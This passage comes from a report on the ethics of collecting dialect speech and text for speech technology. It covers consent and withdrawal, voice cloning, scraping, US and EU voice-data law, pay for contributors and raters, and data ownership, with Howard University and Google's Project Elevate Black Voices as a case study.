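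A combination of consent methods is probably best for most dialect collections. Contributors choose categories of use at the start, and the steward tells them about each new use. If a use falls outside those categories, the steward asks for consent again and should treat silence as a no. European regulators accept a similar combination for scientific research, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains in a summary of its draft guidelines.

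### Evidence from people who stutter

The closest evidence on continuing consent comes from Li and colleagues, who interviewed eight advocates and surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. Stuttering is a neurodevelopmental condition, whereas people learn a dialect from one another. But speech recognisers work poorly for both people who stutter and dialect speakers, and members of both groups often hide how they speak. About 62% of the respondents in China and 53% of those in the United States said they often or always avoided speaking situations because of their stutter.

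Respondents rated how much four factors mattered to their willingness to share recordings, from 1 to 5:

| Factor | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who has access | 4.30 | 4.27 |
| Regular updates on outcomes | 4.48 | 3.59 |
| Anonymity | 4.33 | 3.65 |
| Payment | 3.37 | 2.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people in both countries want continuing updates, but the American scores only partly support this. Americans cared much more about who had access to their data than about how the project was going, and they rated regular updates lowest of four data protections, at 3.71. A steward with little money should therefore first tell contributors who has received their recordings, and treat general project news as optional.

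The survey measured what people value, and rating an update as important takes little effort. Nobody tested whether contributors would read the updates or answer a new request for consent. The respondents came through advocacy and support organisations, so they may be more engaged than most people who stutter. Dialect speakers seldom belong to such organisations, so keeping in touch with them would probably be harder.

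The interviews show that a steward can respect contributors' wishes without asking everyone again. One interviewee, who helps run a large database of disfluent speech, refused to let an art installation use recordings because contributors had not given them for that purpose. The interviewee also deleted one contributor's recordings on request, years after that contributor had agreed to share them. Small organisations may struggle to do as much. Two organisers spent nearly a year, and a good deal of money on legal help, working out how to share Chinese recordings with researchers abroad.

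### A draft form for dialect recordings

A developer could start from the wording below, with no box ticked in advance. The developer should also offer a spoken version, because some fluent dialect speakers have trouble reading a form in the standard variety.

| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | "We will use your recordings to improve speech recognition. May we also use them in products we sell? Yes / No. We will never use them to guess people's race or to monitor calls." |
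| Voice cloning | "We will not make a computer voice that sounds like you. If we ever want to, we will ask you separately, and you can refuse and stay in the project." |
| Sharing | "The people who can hear your recordings now are [names]. May we share them with university researchers? Yes / No. With other companies? Yes / No. With everyone, on the internet? Yes / No. If they are on the internet, a stranger could copy your voice. People who know you may recognise you even without your name." |
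| Retention | "We will keep your recordings until [date]. Then we will delete them or ask you again." |
| Withdrawal | "You can tell us to delete your recordings at any time, without giving a reason, by calling [number] or speaking to [local person]. You keep your payment. We cannot get back copies that other people have downloaded, and we cannot take out what a finished model has already learned." |

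Voice cloning needs separate consent because permission to use a recording does not necessarily include permission to imitate the speaker. For *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), researchers cloned voices from existing collections whose licences covered the recordings. They acknowledge that the speakers never specifically agreed to cloning, and they share the synthetic audio with other researchers only for approved, non-commercial work. This restriction limits misuse, but the speakers still had no chance to refuse the cloning.

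A developer can promise not to clone contributors' voices, but it cannot guarantee that others won't once it publishes the recordings. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish system that can clone a voice. Its professional version requires a live reading, which the company matches to the speaker. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed, and a stranger could falsely state this about any recording on the internet.

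### What withdrawal can achieve

Before release, a developer can fully honor a contributor's withdrawal by deleting the recording, its transcript and any copies that transcribers hold, provided it has kept track of them. It can make the right to withdraw more useful by waiting a month between recording and training and telling contributors the exact date training will start.

After release, the steward can delete its own copy of that speaker's data, publish a new version of the collection without it, and ask recipients to delete their copies. If recipients had to apply for access, the steward knows whom to contact and can make deletion a condition of use, but it does not know who has the files if anyone could download them.

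Deleting a recording after a model has been trained on it does not change the model. Plaintiffs in a 2026 lawsuit against Google allege that its models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, hold the plaintiffs' voices, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing", according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. No court has tested that claim yet, but a developer generally cannot find one person's contribution in the parameters and erase it. Training a new model without the recording removes its influence, but doing this for every request would be expensive. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the existing model, but it is hard to verify that they remove all of the recording's influence.

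A company can realistically promise to leave the recording out of the next version of the recogniser. This protects the speaker's privacy from then on, but does little for someone who withdraws because they object to how the company uses the recogniser. If 2,000 people each gave an hour of speech, deleting one person's recording removes 0.05% of the data, and the recogniser will work just as well for the purpose that person opposes. Only limits on use, agreed at the start, can meet that objection.

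A voice clone reproduces one speaker's voice, so a company can delete the whole clone, and contributors should ask for this. The company behind *Alania-2* deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, but that does not delete the clone.

### Dialect text from social media

Books and newspapers contain little dialect and social media contains a great deal, so developers often scrape (automatically collect) posts. One widely used collection of African American English (AAE) consists of public tweets from 2013. Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor, who published it in 2016, used census data on the places where people tweeted to help identify the dialect.

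The case for scraping text without consent is that the writers chose to post it where anyone may read it, and that no developer could contact millions of writers. A strict consent rule might also hurt dialect speakers, because a model trained only on text from people who had consented would have very little dialect in its training data and would handle it badly.

Critics object that people write posts for a particular context. Someone who jokes with friends in AAE expects that strangers may read the joke, but not that a company will use it to teach a chatbot to use AAE. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting where people shared it, so making a post public does not make every use of it acceptable. *Can AI be Consentful?* adds that scraping gives people no notice and so no chance to refuse. Scraping can also harm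 dialect speakers as a group, including those who never post, because the posts could be used to train software that sorts people by dialect.

The objection is stronger for some uses than for others. The transcription rules for Aboriginal English were drafted from public YouTube videos and reveal little about any one speaker. But a chatbot that writes AAE imitates the people who wrote the posts, and the worries about stereotypes and appropriation in Sandoval and colleagues' survey apply even if every post was public.

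Developers commonly treat public availability or an open licence as enough permission to use someone's speech or text. For example, the real speech used to train *Alania-2* came from public YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences. The uploader grants such a licence and may not be the person speaking in the video.

A developer that wants a few hundred posts can ask the writers for permission. If it wants millions, it can at least announce the collection where speakers will see it, let them opt out, and remove posts that their writers later delete. It should also avoid quoting posts word for word, because someone could search for the quotation and find the writer.

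### The law on voice data

The strictest American law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA. Before collecting a person's voiceprint, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must destroy the voiceprint once the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell or otherwise profit from a voiceprint, even if the person agrees. Courts can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

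The Act has large gaps for dialect projects. It exempts state and local government agencies, and it excludes writing samples, so it does not protect scraped text. It also lists voiceprints without defining them, so a defendant could argue that an ordinary recording, or a model trained on one, is not a voiceprint. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a federal court in California refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from this ruling that companies face legal risk if their voice data could identify someone, even if they never use it that way.

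In May 2026, Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*). They accuse Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung of training voice AI on their recordings without permission. Apple replied that the plaintiffs had shown only that their recordings were on the internet, not that Apple had used them (The American Bazaar, 2026, *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training*). The allegations were still unproven in October (Yelovets, *When a voice becomes data*).

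Apple's defence points to a problem for any dialect speaker whose voice is online, because outsiders usually cannot see what a company trained on. People who signed a form at least have evidence that the developer holds their recordings. Informal promises may also count as contracts. In two voice actors' case against the voice-cloning company Lovo, a New York court held that electronic messages can meet the legal requirement for a signed, written contract, even when the senders use screen names. The court dismissed the actors' copyright claim over training, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025).

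Legal consent can also fall short of the conditions set out above. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a California voiceprint suit against Meta, finding that the user had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). A court can find an agreement sufficient even if the person who accepted it did not clearly understand what it allowed.

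In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings and posts by anyone who can be identified. Consent must be specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using this data. A company can also rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own, and then it does not have to ask first.

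The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes voiceprints used to identify people and data revealing ethnic origin, such as labels of speakers' ethnicity. In draft guidelines on scientific research, the EDPB (2026) proposed that explicit consent to the use of such data may be broad or dynamic. Baker Botts' *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* explains that researchers may also be able to use sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This could cover some dialect posts. Commercially funded work can count as research, but work meant only to improve a company's product may not.

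European law may soon require consent less often. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to support a rule that would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, a legal ground that does not require consent. Many companies already rely on this ground for AI, though whether they may do so is disputed, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The rule is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The GDPR already lets people object to processing on this ground, but a Bavarian speaker would first have to find out that a company was using their posts.

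## Paying contributors and raters

Contributors sign a consent form allowing certain uses of their speech, and payment is often all they get in return. Published rates range from nothing to $75 an hour, partly because organisations disagree about whether they are paying for a favour, an hour's labour, expert knowledge or a stake in a product.

### Five standards of pay

Some projects do not pay contributors. Common Voice, a public collection of speech started by Mozilla, relies on volunteers, according to its *Community Playbook*. The language charity CLEAR Global looked first to its existing volunteer translators when it collected Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic, according to its *6.1 Identifying contributor profiles*. The development charity Evidence Action argues for this approach on the grounds that money can displace people's wish to help, although it gave its own volunteers a stipend.

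Volunteering produces very uneven results across languages. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, has more than 1,183 hours of checked speech on Common Voice. But *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) reports that six South African languages together had nine hours from 28 speakers. The Swivuriso project paid its contributors and collected about 3,000 hours in seven languages, but it also had money for staff and recruitment, so pay alone doesn't explain the difference. Unpaid work is easier to defend when the speakers' own community can use the result than when a company will sell it.

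Researchers who hire people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, usually use the local minimum wage as a baseline for pay, according to Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. American law does not require this, because it treats these "crowdworkers" as independent contractors, whom the minimum wage does not cover, according to Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*. Older studies that they cite found that, without minimum-wage protection, workers had median earnings of roughly $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum of $7.25.

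A living wage is what people need to live on in a particular place, which can be well above the legal minimum. WageIndicator's *Annual Report 2025* describes a "Living Tariff" tool for self-employed people that adds taxes and work expenses. In its *End of The Year 2025*, Karya, an Indian nonprofit that sells language data, promises living-wage benchmarks on a platform it is building for India's government. These calculations assume regular work, whereas a dialect contributor may record for one hour in total. A living wage is still a sensible minimum rate for that hour, but it would be wrong to describe the payment as a livelihood.

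Under a professional standard, speakers earn what other experts earn. A guide from the University of Virginia (2025) matches each service from a community expert to an academic equivalent. Someone who joins a panel discussion is paid as a professor, at $75 an hour, including an hour of planning. To support treating experience as expertise, Díaz and colleagues cite a study of tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which people with ties to the community labelled the tweets very differently from trained graduate students in social work. Dialect speakers who can tell a habitual "be" from a mistake have the same kind of knowledge.

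Employers don't reliably pay extra for such knowledge. TELUS Digital's *Personalized Internet Assessor*, a job advertisement for Spanish speakers who rate search results, offered about $14 an hour. *Content Reviewer*, which advertised similar work in American English, offered the same, so raters earned nothing extra for the second language. Pay can be higher when a buyer needs a particular accent. *Paid Voice Recording Project, 100% Remote, USA* offered $30 per approved hour to people with a Southern US accent.

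The objection to professional rates is their cost. A budget of $9,000 buys 120 hours at $75 but 500 hours at $18, and a test with too few raters may not detect a real difference between two systems. A developer can reasonably pay the professional rate to speakers who write transcription rules or train others, and a lower rate, still above a living wage, to those who answer a short questionnaire.

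The last standard gives contributors a share of later revenue, which is appealing because nobody knows what a recording is worth when it is made. Karya is the best-known example. The Recording Club, a Los Angeles company that records voices in 16 dialects and languages, instead adds a licensing fee to its hourly pay, so speakers receive a known sum whether or not the recordings sell.

### What named projects pay

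| Project | Work | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *AfriVoices-KE*, Kenya | Recording speech | $16 per validated hour |
| *AfriVoices-KE*, Kenya | Transcribing | $38 per hour |
| Karya, India | Reading sentences aloud | $5 per hour, plus a bonus |
| Sandoval and colleagues, United States | Judging and answering questions about AAE text | about $18.13 per hour |
| The Recording Club, United States | Recording speech | $30 per hour, plus a licensing fee |

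Sandoval and colleagues report paying two and a half times the US federal minimum wage, which is $18.13 an hour. This is above the lowest rate that Mechanical Turk workers told Huang and colleagues they would accept, which averaged $13.72 an hour.

The Kenyan rate of $16 is for a validated hour, meaning an hour of finished audio. In trials for *AfriVoices-KE*, people read about 350 sentences in an hour of raw recording, but a validated hour required 800 to 1,000. A contributor reading from a script would therefore record for 2.3 to 2.9 hours to earn $16, or about $5.60 to $7 an hour, not counting time spent on training and uploads. That is probably still well above Kenya's minimum wage, as the project says its rates are. Transcribers would earn $7.60 an hour if their $38 is for an hour of audio that takes five hours to transcribe.

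Marivate and colleagues set different rates for different languages, to reflect what they call "specific engagement needs", but don't report the rates. Speakers of less common languages may well be harder to recruit, but without the figures a contributor can't tell whether they earned less than someone who did the same work in another language.

In its playbook for collecting voice data (*6.6 Recognition*), CLEAR Global advises rewarding people at several thresholds, so that those who record only a little also get something. Thresholds are simple to administer, but unlike an hourly rate, they can leave some work unrewarded. If rewards come at 300 and 600 clips, someone who stops at 590 gets nothing for the last 290. A project that uses thresholds should pay people who leave for any clips recorded since the last threshold.

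### From a price per item to an hourly rate

Raters often earn a fixed price per item, which makes low pay hard to see. The rate that matters is:

hourly rate = total payment ÷ all hours spent, including instructions and rejected work

If a developer pays a rater $0.60 to judge each chatbot reply and assumes that each takes two minutes, the expected wage is $18 an hour. But if each reply takes three minutes and the rater first spends 20 unpaid minutes on instructions, a batch of 100 replies takes 320 minutes and pays $60, or $11.25 an hour. To reach $18.13 an hour, the developer would have to pay $96.69 for the batch, or about $0.97 per reply.

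Even $0.97 per reply is too little for people who judge only a few replies, because reading the instructions takes up a larger share of their time. A rater who judges ten replies would earn $9.70 for 50 minutes, or $11.64 an hour. Short assignments are common in dialect work (Sandoval and colleagues gave each rater about eight exchanges). It is fairer to pay $6.04 for reading the instructions and then $0.91 per reply. Everyone who works at the expected speed then earns slightly over $18.13 an hour, however many replies they judge.

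The developer has to measure how long the work takes in a pilot. Raters' own estimates tend to be too high, and Huang and colleagues cite a study in which the estimates exceeded the observed time by 38%. A price based on the average time underpays slower raters. Someone who needs four minutes per reply would earn $13.86 an hour for a hundred replies under the scheme above. If older speakers work more slowly, the developer would be paying them less per hour for judgements it may find especially hard to get. It can avoid this by paying by the hour or by basing the price on the slower raters in the pilot.

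Unpaid time lowers hourly earnings further. Díaz and colleagues cite a report that crowdworkers spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly on finding tasks, for every paid hour. At that ratio, $18.13 an hour becomes $13.95. A developer that invites the same raters back for several rounds saves them some of this time.

### Who bears the cost of rejected work

Paying only for accepted work protects developers from careless contributors, but it can leave careful contributors unpaid. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear. Some platforms let customers keep and use work they have refused to pay for.

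Dialect speakers run an extra risk because a reviewer may mistake a feature of their dialect for an error. In *AfriVoices-KE*, reviewers rejected between 6% and 17% of spontaneous recordings, depending on the language. Of all rejected recordings, 30.5% had too much background noise, and 9.4% had long pauses or slow speech. Noise often depends on housing, and people with little money are less likely to have a quiet room. Pauses may be part of how someone talks, as they are in Wadeye, where silence can carry meaning. A project that pays only for validated speech could therefore pay people less for speaking naturally and lead them to change how they speak.

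Igbo API, which collects recordings in Igbo, at first paid only for audio that reviewers had verified and added to the collection. Feedback and software faults suggested that this was unfair to the team, so the project began paying for all the audio people recorded. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions on digital platforms, gives credit to companies that pay for all completed work and guard against unfair rejection. A developer can pay for all completed work and still refuse payment for fraud, provided that a fluent speaker reviews each refusal and the contributor can appeal.

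### Karya's wages and royalties

Karya hires people in rural India to do data work on their phones. In 2023 TIME reported that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and a 50% bonus once the recordings passed a check. One woman earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading aloud in Kannada, roughly what her teaching job left her in a month after bus fares. NDTV reported the same $5 rate in 2026, when it was worth about a tenth more in rupees than in 2023.

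Karya also promises royalties. It licenses its datasets under terms that require another payment to contributors whenever someone else buys the data, as a Karya representative explains in Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*. TIME reported that all the revenue from a resale goes to the people who made the dataset, in proportion to their hours:

one person's royalty = resale revenue × that person's hours ÷ everyone's hours

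If a 2,000-hour dataset resold for $20,000, a person who had worked on it for six hours would receive $60, twice their original $30. If it never resold, they would receive nothing more.

It is unclear how much Karya has paid in royalties. Its published figures for July 2026 show $4.42 million in wages and more than 200,000 registered workers, or at most $22 each on average, but no total for royalties. Karya has also released its Vaani recordings of Indian dialects, to which 48,000 people contributed, for free. This helps anyone building a dialect recogniser, but companies can now download the recordings instead of buying them, so the contributors are unlikely to receive much more money.

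Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. Most of the value went to aggregators, the companies that gather and sell other people's data, while documented royalties to creators rounded to zero. Many deals kept their terms secret, so some creators may have earned more than was documented. Contributors should still treat a royalty as a possible extra, and a developer should never use one to justify a low hourly rate.

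Karya's example does not prove that every company could pay contributors as Karya does, because grants covered the salaries of all 24 of its full-time staff in 2023. Without those grants, Karya would have had to pay both staff and contributors from the same sales revenue.

### How pay affects who takes part and the quality of the data

Good pay alone does not attract a cross-section of speakers. When Karya opened its app to everyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste, according to TIME. Karya then had local nonprofits give access codes to poorer and more marginalised people, and the average worker is now a woman in her early twenties.

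In *AfriVoices-KE*, students and unemployed people made up 53.5% of contributors and employed people only 8.8%. The project struggled to recruit people over 50, even though it paid them. Its app also often failed on older, cheaper phones, a problem that higher pay could not fix. Working conditions may matter as much as money. Karya cites an experiment with 1,670 households in West Bengal in which women were three times as likely to take a job when the work was flexible and home-based. A dialect project that needs farmers or parents of small children may therefore recruit more of them by offering evening sessions and childcare than by paying another $5 an hour.

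The minimum rates in Huang and colleagues' survey suggest that low pay drives people away, but very high pay on an open website also causes problems. Workers told them that it attracts spammers, and that honest workers then rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Workers rush partly because they are competing for tasks, so if a developer reserves a fixed number of items for each rater, nobody gains by racing the others.

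High pay may also tempt people to claim a dialect they don't speak. Nearly half the workers in the same survey said they had lied on demographic questions. Privacy was a common motive, so this isn't a measure of fraud, but it makes a ticked box weak evidence that someone speaks AAE. Marivate and colleagues checked language skills with a short voice test and used identity documents and facial verification to prevent fraud. But many people in the Kenyan project were uneasy about giving even an ID or phone number. A conversation with a fluent speaker would be better evidence of dialect than an identity document.

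Karya's high wages may improve quality. Kalika Bali, a linguist at Microsoft Research and an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, told TIME that errors in Karya's data were usually below 1%, far fewer than in most data for AI. But Karya also checks recordings before it awards the bonus. Without a comparison of similar people doing the same task at different rates, it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from pay.

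### Can pay be too high or too low?

Research ethicists worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. They also worry about exploitation, in which a developer takes unfair advantage of people with few alternatives. Avoiding undue inducement seems to require lower pay, while avoiding exploitation seems to require higher pay, and both problems are most serious for people who badly need money.

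The Kannada speaker who earned a month's income in six hours planned to put some of it towards a family medical debt, so she could hardly have treated the offer as optional. But if Karya had paid her a twentieth as much, the recordings would have been just as easy to copy or misuse. She might also have worked many more hours to reach the sum she needed, and so handed over more recordings. If a recording could seriously harm the speaker, the developer should change the project, for example by not publishing the audio, because cutting pay doesn't remove the risk.

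The worry about inducement is more convincing when the money depends on saying yes. Someone who has paid for a bus and given up a morning's work will find it hard to refuse and go home with nothing. A developer can pay for the briefing whether or not the person agrees to record. The Recording Club similarly pays $30 an hour for a 90-minute audition, even if it doesn't choose the speaker. The hourly rate should also stay the same whichever uses a contributor allows. If the developer wants to buy further rights, such as permission to clone a voice, it can offer a separate fee later, when the person's pay for the day no longer depends on the answer.

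Exploitation is harder to recognise because both sides may gain from an unfair deal. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 70.4% of workers said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere. This explains why they accept the work, but it doesn't make the pay fair. It helps to compare wages with the price the buyer pays for the data. Manu Chopra, one of Karya's founders, described a centre in Mumbai where people labelled images for 30 rupees an hour, just under $0.40. Chopra estimated the going rate for the data at at least ten times that. The company could probably have paid workers far more and still covered its costs.

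Employers sometimes reply that high wages would do harm. The late founder of Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, argued in 2018 that higher pay could disrupt local economies. Many data workers told TIME's reporter that this was a convenient story for companies that profit from their labour. A new industry that suddenly offered high pay could in principle draw teachers out of schools, but a few hours of recording will not. Karya also caps each person's total earnings at $1,500, about the average annual income in India in 2023, so that more people can take part. The cap limits any disruption, but it also prevents anyone from making a career of the work.

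For ordinary recording and rating, then, paying too little is more likely to wrong people than paying too much. The tasks are brief, and the risks are modest if the developer keeps its promises about how it will use the data, so generous pay gives people little reason to act against their own interests.

### Equal pay or local rates

A dialect may have speakers in countries with very different wages. A Nigerian Pidgin speaker in Lagos and one in Houston can supply equally useful recordings. Paying them equally reflects the value of their work and removes the incentive to record only where wages are lowest.

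Local rates reflect what money buys in each place. The GitLab Foundation's *Honorarium Policy for External Parties* sets a range of $50 to $100 for taking part in a focus group and instructs staff to consider the geographic market. Local rates can also buy more hours of work. A budget of $10,000 pays for 2,000 hours at Karya's $5 but only about 550 at $18.13. More hours usually mean a better recogniser, which benefits the same speakers. The weakness of this argument is that it sets no lower limit on pay, since even lower rates would buy more hours.

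A reasonable compromise is to pay contributors separately for their time and for the use of their recordings. Pay for time can vary with the cost of living, as long as it never falls below a local living wage. Licensing fees or royalties should be equal, because the buyer gets the same value from a recording wherever the speaker lives. Different rates within one country are seldom justified. An Aboriginal English speaker in Alice Springs should earn the same as one in Perth, plus any extra travel costs.

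### Committee members and community organisations

Unlike contributors, advisers read documents, attend meetings and answer to their neighbours for the result. At Virginia's rate of $75 an hour, a committee of eight that met six times a year for two hours, with an hour's reading each time, would cost $10,800 a year. The Government of British Columbia's *Design research compensation guidance* suggests $1 a minute, in Canadian dollars, for some research activities. It instead describes an honorarium, a lump sum given in thanks, for Indigenous people who offer a service such as a blessing, and advises staff to ask which form of recognition would be appropriate.

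Members also have expenses, such as the transport, childcare and shared food listed in the University of Waterloo's *Equitable Compensation for Community Engagement*. It is best to agree on pay and expenses at the start. The University of British Columbia warns that institutions often bring up pay late and then process it slowly, which spoils the thanks that the money is meant to express.

Paid advisers may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them, but if the work is unpaid, only people with another income can afford to serve. The developer can pay members for attendance, however they vote, and fix the fee for a whole term so that the developer can't drop a critic halfway through. If a university or foundation holds the money, the developer has even less leverage.

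Community organisations need payment for staff time, rooms and recruitment, since a church or land council that spends weeks finding speakers has less time for its other work. Paying per recruit is risky. *AfriVoices-KE* paid coordinators for Maasai and Somali 700 shillings for each person who joined and completed an hour of validated speech, more than a third of the 2,000 shillings the speaker earned. A coordinator paid this way loses money whenever someone declines or withdraws, which creates a motive to pressure people who may already find it hard to refuse. A daily rate, which the same project gave its field mobilisers as an allowance, pays for the work without creating that motive.

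### Welfare benefits and paperwork

Extra income can reduce a person's welfare benefits. If a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, a rater paid $18.13 an hour keeps about $9 of it. A fixed income limit can be worse, because a payment that takes someone just over the limit may end a benefit worth much more than the payment. Gift cards don't necessarily help, as many schemes count them as income.

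The people fair-pay projects most want to reach are often those most at risk of losing welfare benefits if their income rises. Nearly a third of Karya's workers are enrolled in at least one government welfare scheme, such as ration cards for households below the poverty line. Typical Karya earnings are probably too small to affect eligibility, but a worker approaching the $1,500 cap would have reason to check.

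Before anyone starts work, developers should say how much they will pay, when they will pay it, and what they will report to the tax authorities. They can offer to spread payments over several months, reimburse expenses separately, or pay for an hour with a benefits adviser. They should let people accept less than the full fee, but they should never suggest this to save money, and they should never advise anyone to hide income.

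Paperwork can exclude people too. Britain's Health Research Authority, which pays members of the public to advise it, does not currently ask them for identity checks, and its right-to-work checks are not mandatory. It says it may reconsider if the rules or the advisers' tax status change. Payment speed also affects trust. Many *AfriVoices-KE* contributors had expected cash as soon as they finished recording and were wary when it did not come. Karya's payments arrived within hours, which helped persuade people who had first thought the offer was a scam.

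### Authorship and other recognition

Some contributors want credit as well as money. CLEAR Global publicly thanks its most active contributors as "Voice Stars". It also promotes people to "trusted linguists", who check other people's recordings, as *6.4 Strategies to keep people involved* describes. Promotion recognises skill, and it should bring higher pay because checking is harder than reading aloud. Leaderboards are more doubtful because they reward quantity and reveal who took part in a project that may have promised anonymity.

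Authorship is the most valuable credit an academic project can give. Sandoval and colleagues use their acknowledgements to thank the Black Americans who took part, but the five authors are all researchers. The paper on NaijaVoices, a collection of 1,800 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá speech, instead lists the "NaijaVoices Community" among its authors. A collective name credits people without revealing whose voices are in the data, as individual names would.

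An author normally has to contribute to the ideas or analysis and take responsibility for the paper. Someone who reads sentences for an hour does neither, but a speaker who writes the transcription rules or explains why raters disagreed has done as much as many co-authors. Researchers should offer these speakers authorship early enough for them to read drafts and object to them. *The Yarning Corpus*, which Collard co-wrote with Rodríguez Louro, is an example of shared authorship.

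Credit can't replace wages, because a publication helps a graduate student find a job but doesn't help a retired farmer pay the heating bill. A collective byline also raises the problem of who may speak for a community, because it suggests that members who dislike the paper's conclusions agreed to them. Naming the group of contributors and stating how its members approved the text claims less and is easier to defend.

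## Who owns and licenses the dialect data

After contributors have recorded their speech and been paid, whoever holds the recordings decides who else may use them. These decisions continue for as long as the files exist.

### Owner, steward and licensee

Nobody owns a dialect, but a person or organisation can own a particular set of recordings, transcripts or texts, usually through copyright or a contract, and may sell, delete or give it away. A steward also decides who may use the data and for what, but must consider the interests of others, such as the speakers. A licence permits the licensee, such as a company or researcher, to use the data under stated conditions. It gives the licensee no say over who else may use the data.

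One organisation can both own dialect recordings and act as steward for the speakers, and the two roles may conflict. If a company offers a large sum for recordings that would help it monitor prison calls, the organisation is free to accept as owner but should probably refuse as steward.

Speakers often neither own nor manage the data on their dialect. *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* (2025) describes a collection of speech in Bambara, a language of Mali. Broadcasters such as Radio Benkouma allowed recordings from their archives to be released under an open-source licence, but the people on air had spoken for a programme, not for a speech recogniser. Copyright can also keep dialect text out of a collection, regardless of what the speakers want. Stanford PACS's *AAVE A Collection of AAVE* (2023) reports that books were the hardest texts to source for this reason.

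### Project Elevate Black Voices

In Project Elevate Black Voices, Howard University owns and stewards a collection of AAE speech, and Google is a licensee. Heldreth (2023) describes their roles in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. Google pays for the project, provides the data collection infrastructure, researches user experience and receives a licence to use the data commercially. Howard recruits participants, manages suppliers, maintains the collection and coordinates the work with other historically Black colleges and universities.

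Google could not simply use recordings from its own products, because Black users had learned to code-switch when they talked to machines and their commands rarely contained the speech that the machines got wrong. Google had tried to find African American English in its data with software that classifies dialects, but it did not find enough.

The project team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed culture, technology and the growth of AI. Attendees could ask what would happen to their data, and at the end of each event the team invited them to sign up for three weeks of recording. According to Howard University, the team collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states. Washingtonian reports that more than 530 people took part, answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?", and that a Black-owned company transcribed the recordings.

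Participants received up to $599 each. They supplied a little over an hour of speech on average, though taking part will have taken longer. Someone who received the full sum earned more than the $18.13 an hour that Sandoval and colleagues paid, unless they worked over 33 hours in the three weeks, which seems unlikely. The limit may have been chosen for tax reasons, since American organisations then generally had to report payments of $600 or more.

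In June 2025 Howard released the first version of the dataset to researchers at HBCUs, who apply for access to use it in specific projects. Howard said it would consider other users later and give priority to those who share its values. WTOP's *Speech recognition programs don’t get everything right, especially if you’re Black* (2025) reported that there was no date for licensing the data to other companies. In August, The Hilltop's *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users* (2025) reported that Google was still the only company using the data and that Howard was exploring paid licences.

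Access does not seem to have widened since. *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (Hill, October 2026) reported that the two partners were using the dataset to improve speech recognition for Black users. But neither partner seems to have published error rates from before and after Google used the recordings, so outsiders can't tell how much the recordings helped.

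Lucretia Williams, who led the project, often uses Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa as examples of the problem. Apple and Amazon cannot use the recordings to improve these assistants as long as Google is the only company with access. Howard's caution protects contributors from careless companies, but it also gives Google an advantage over its competitors and leaves many AAE speakers with the same products as before.

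The team has discussed its doubts in public. It presented a case study of the project in Yokohama in 2025, and Williams wrote a chapter for the book *AI for Community*. Howard University's *A Tool for All* quotes Williams as constantly asking, "Are we going about this the right way?" Williams writes that when powerful institutions hold Black people's data, it "historically has never ended well", but also that future technology will exclude Black people if the data leaves them out. The arrangement with Howard is meant to avoid both outcomes.

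### What Howard controls after Google has trained

Howard had the most bargaining power before Google had the recordings, because Google needed natural AAE and could not get it from its own users. Once a model has been trained on the recordings, neither Howard nor a contributor who withdraws can take back what the model learned. Howard owns the recordings but presumably not the models that Google trains on them.

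Howard can still enforce whatever Google agreed to. Gloria Washington, the project's principal investigator, says in NPR's *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English* that Google accepted guidelines forbidding it to look for the people who gave their voices. Other companies that use the dataset must not "further marginalize" these people. The ban on tracing contributors is specific enough to enforce, but a company could dispute what counts as marginalizing someone.

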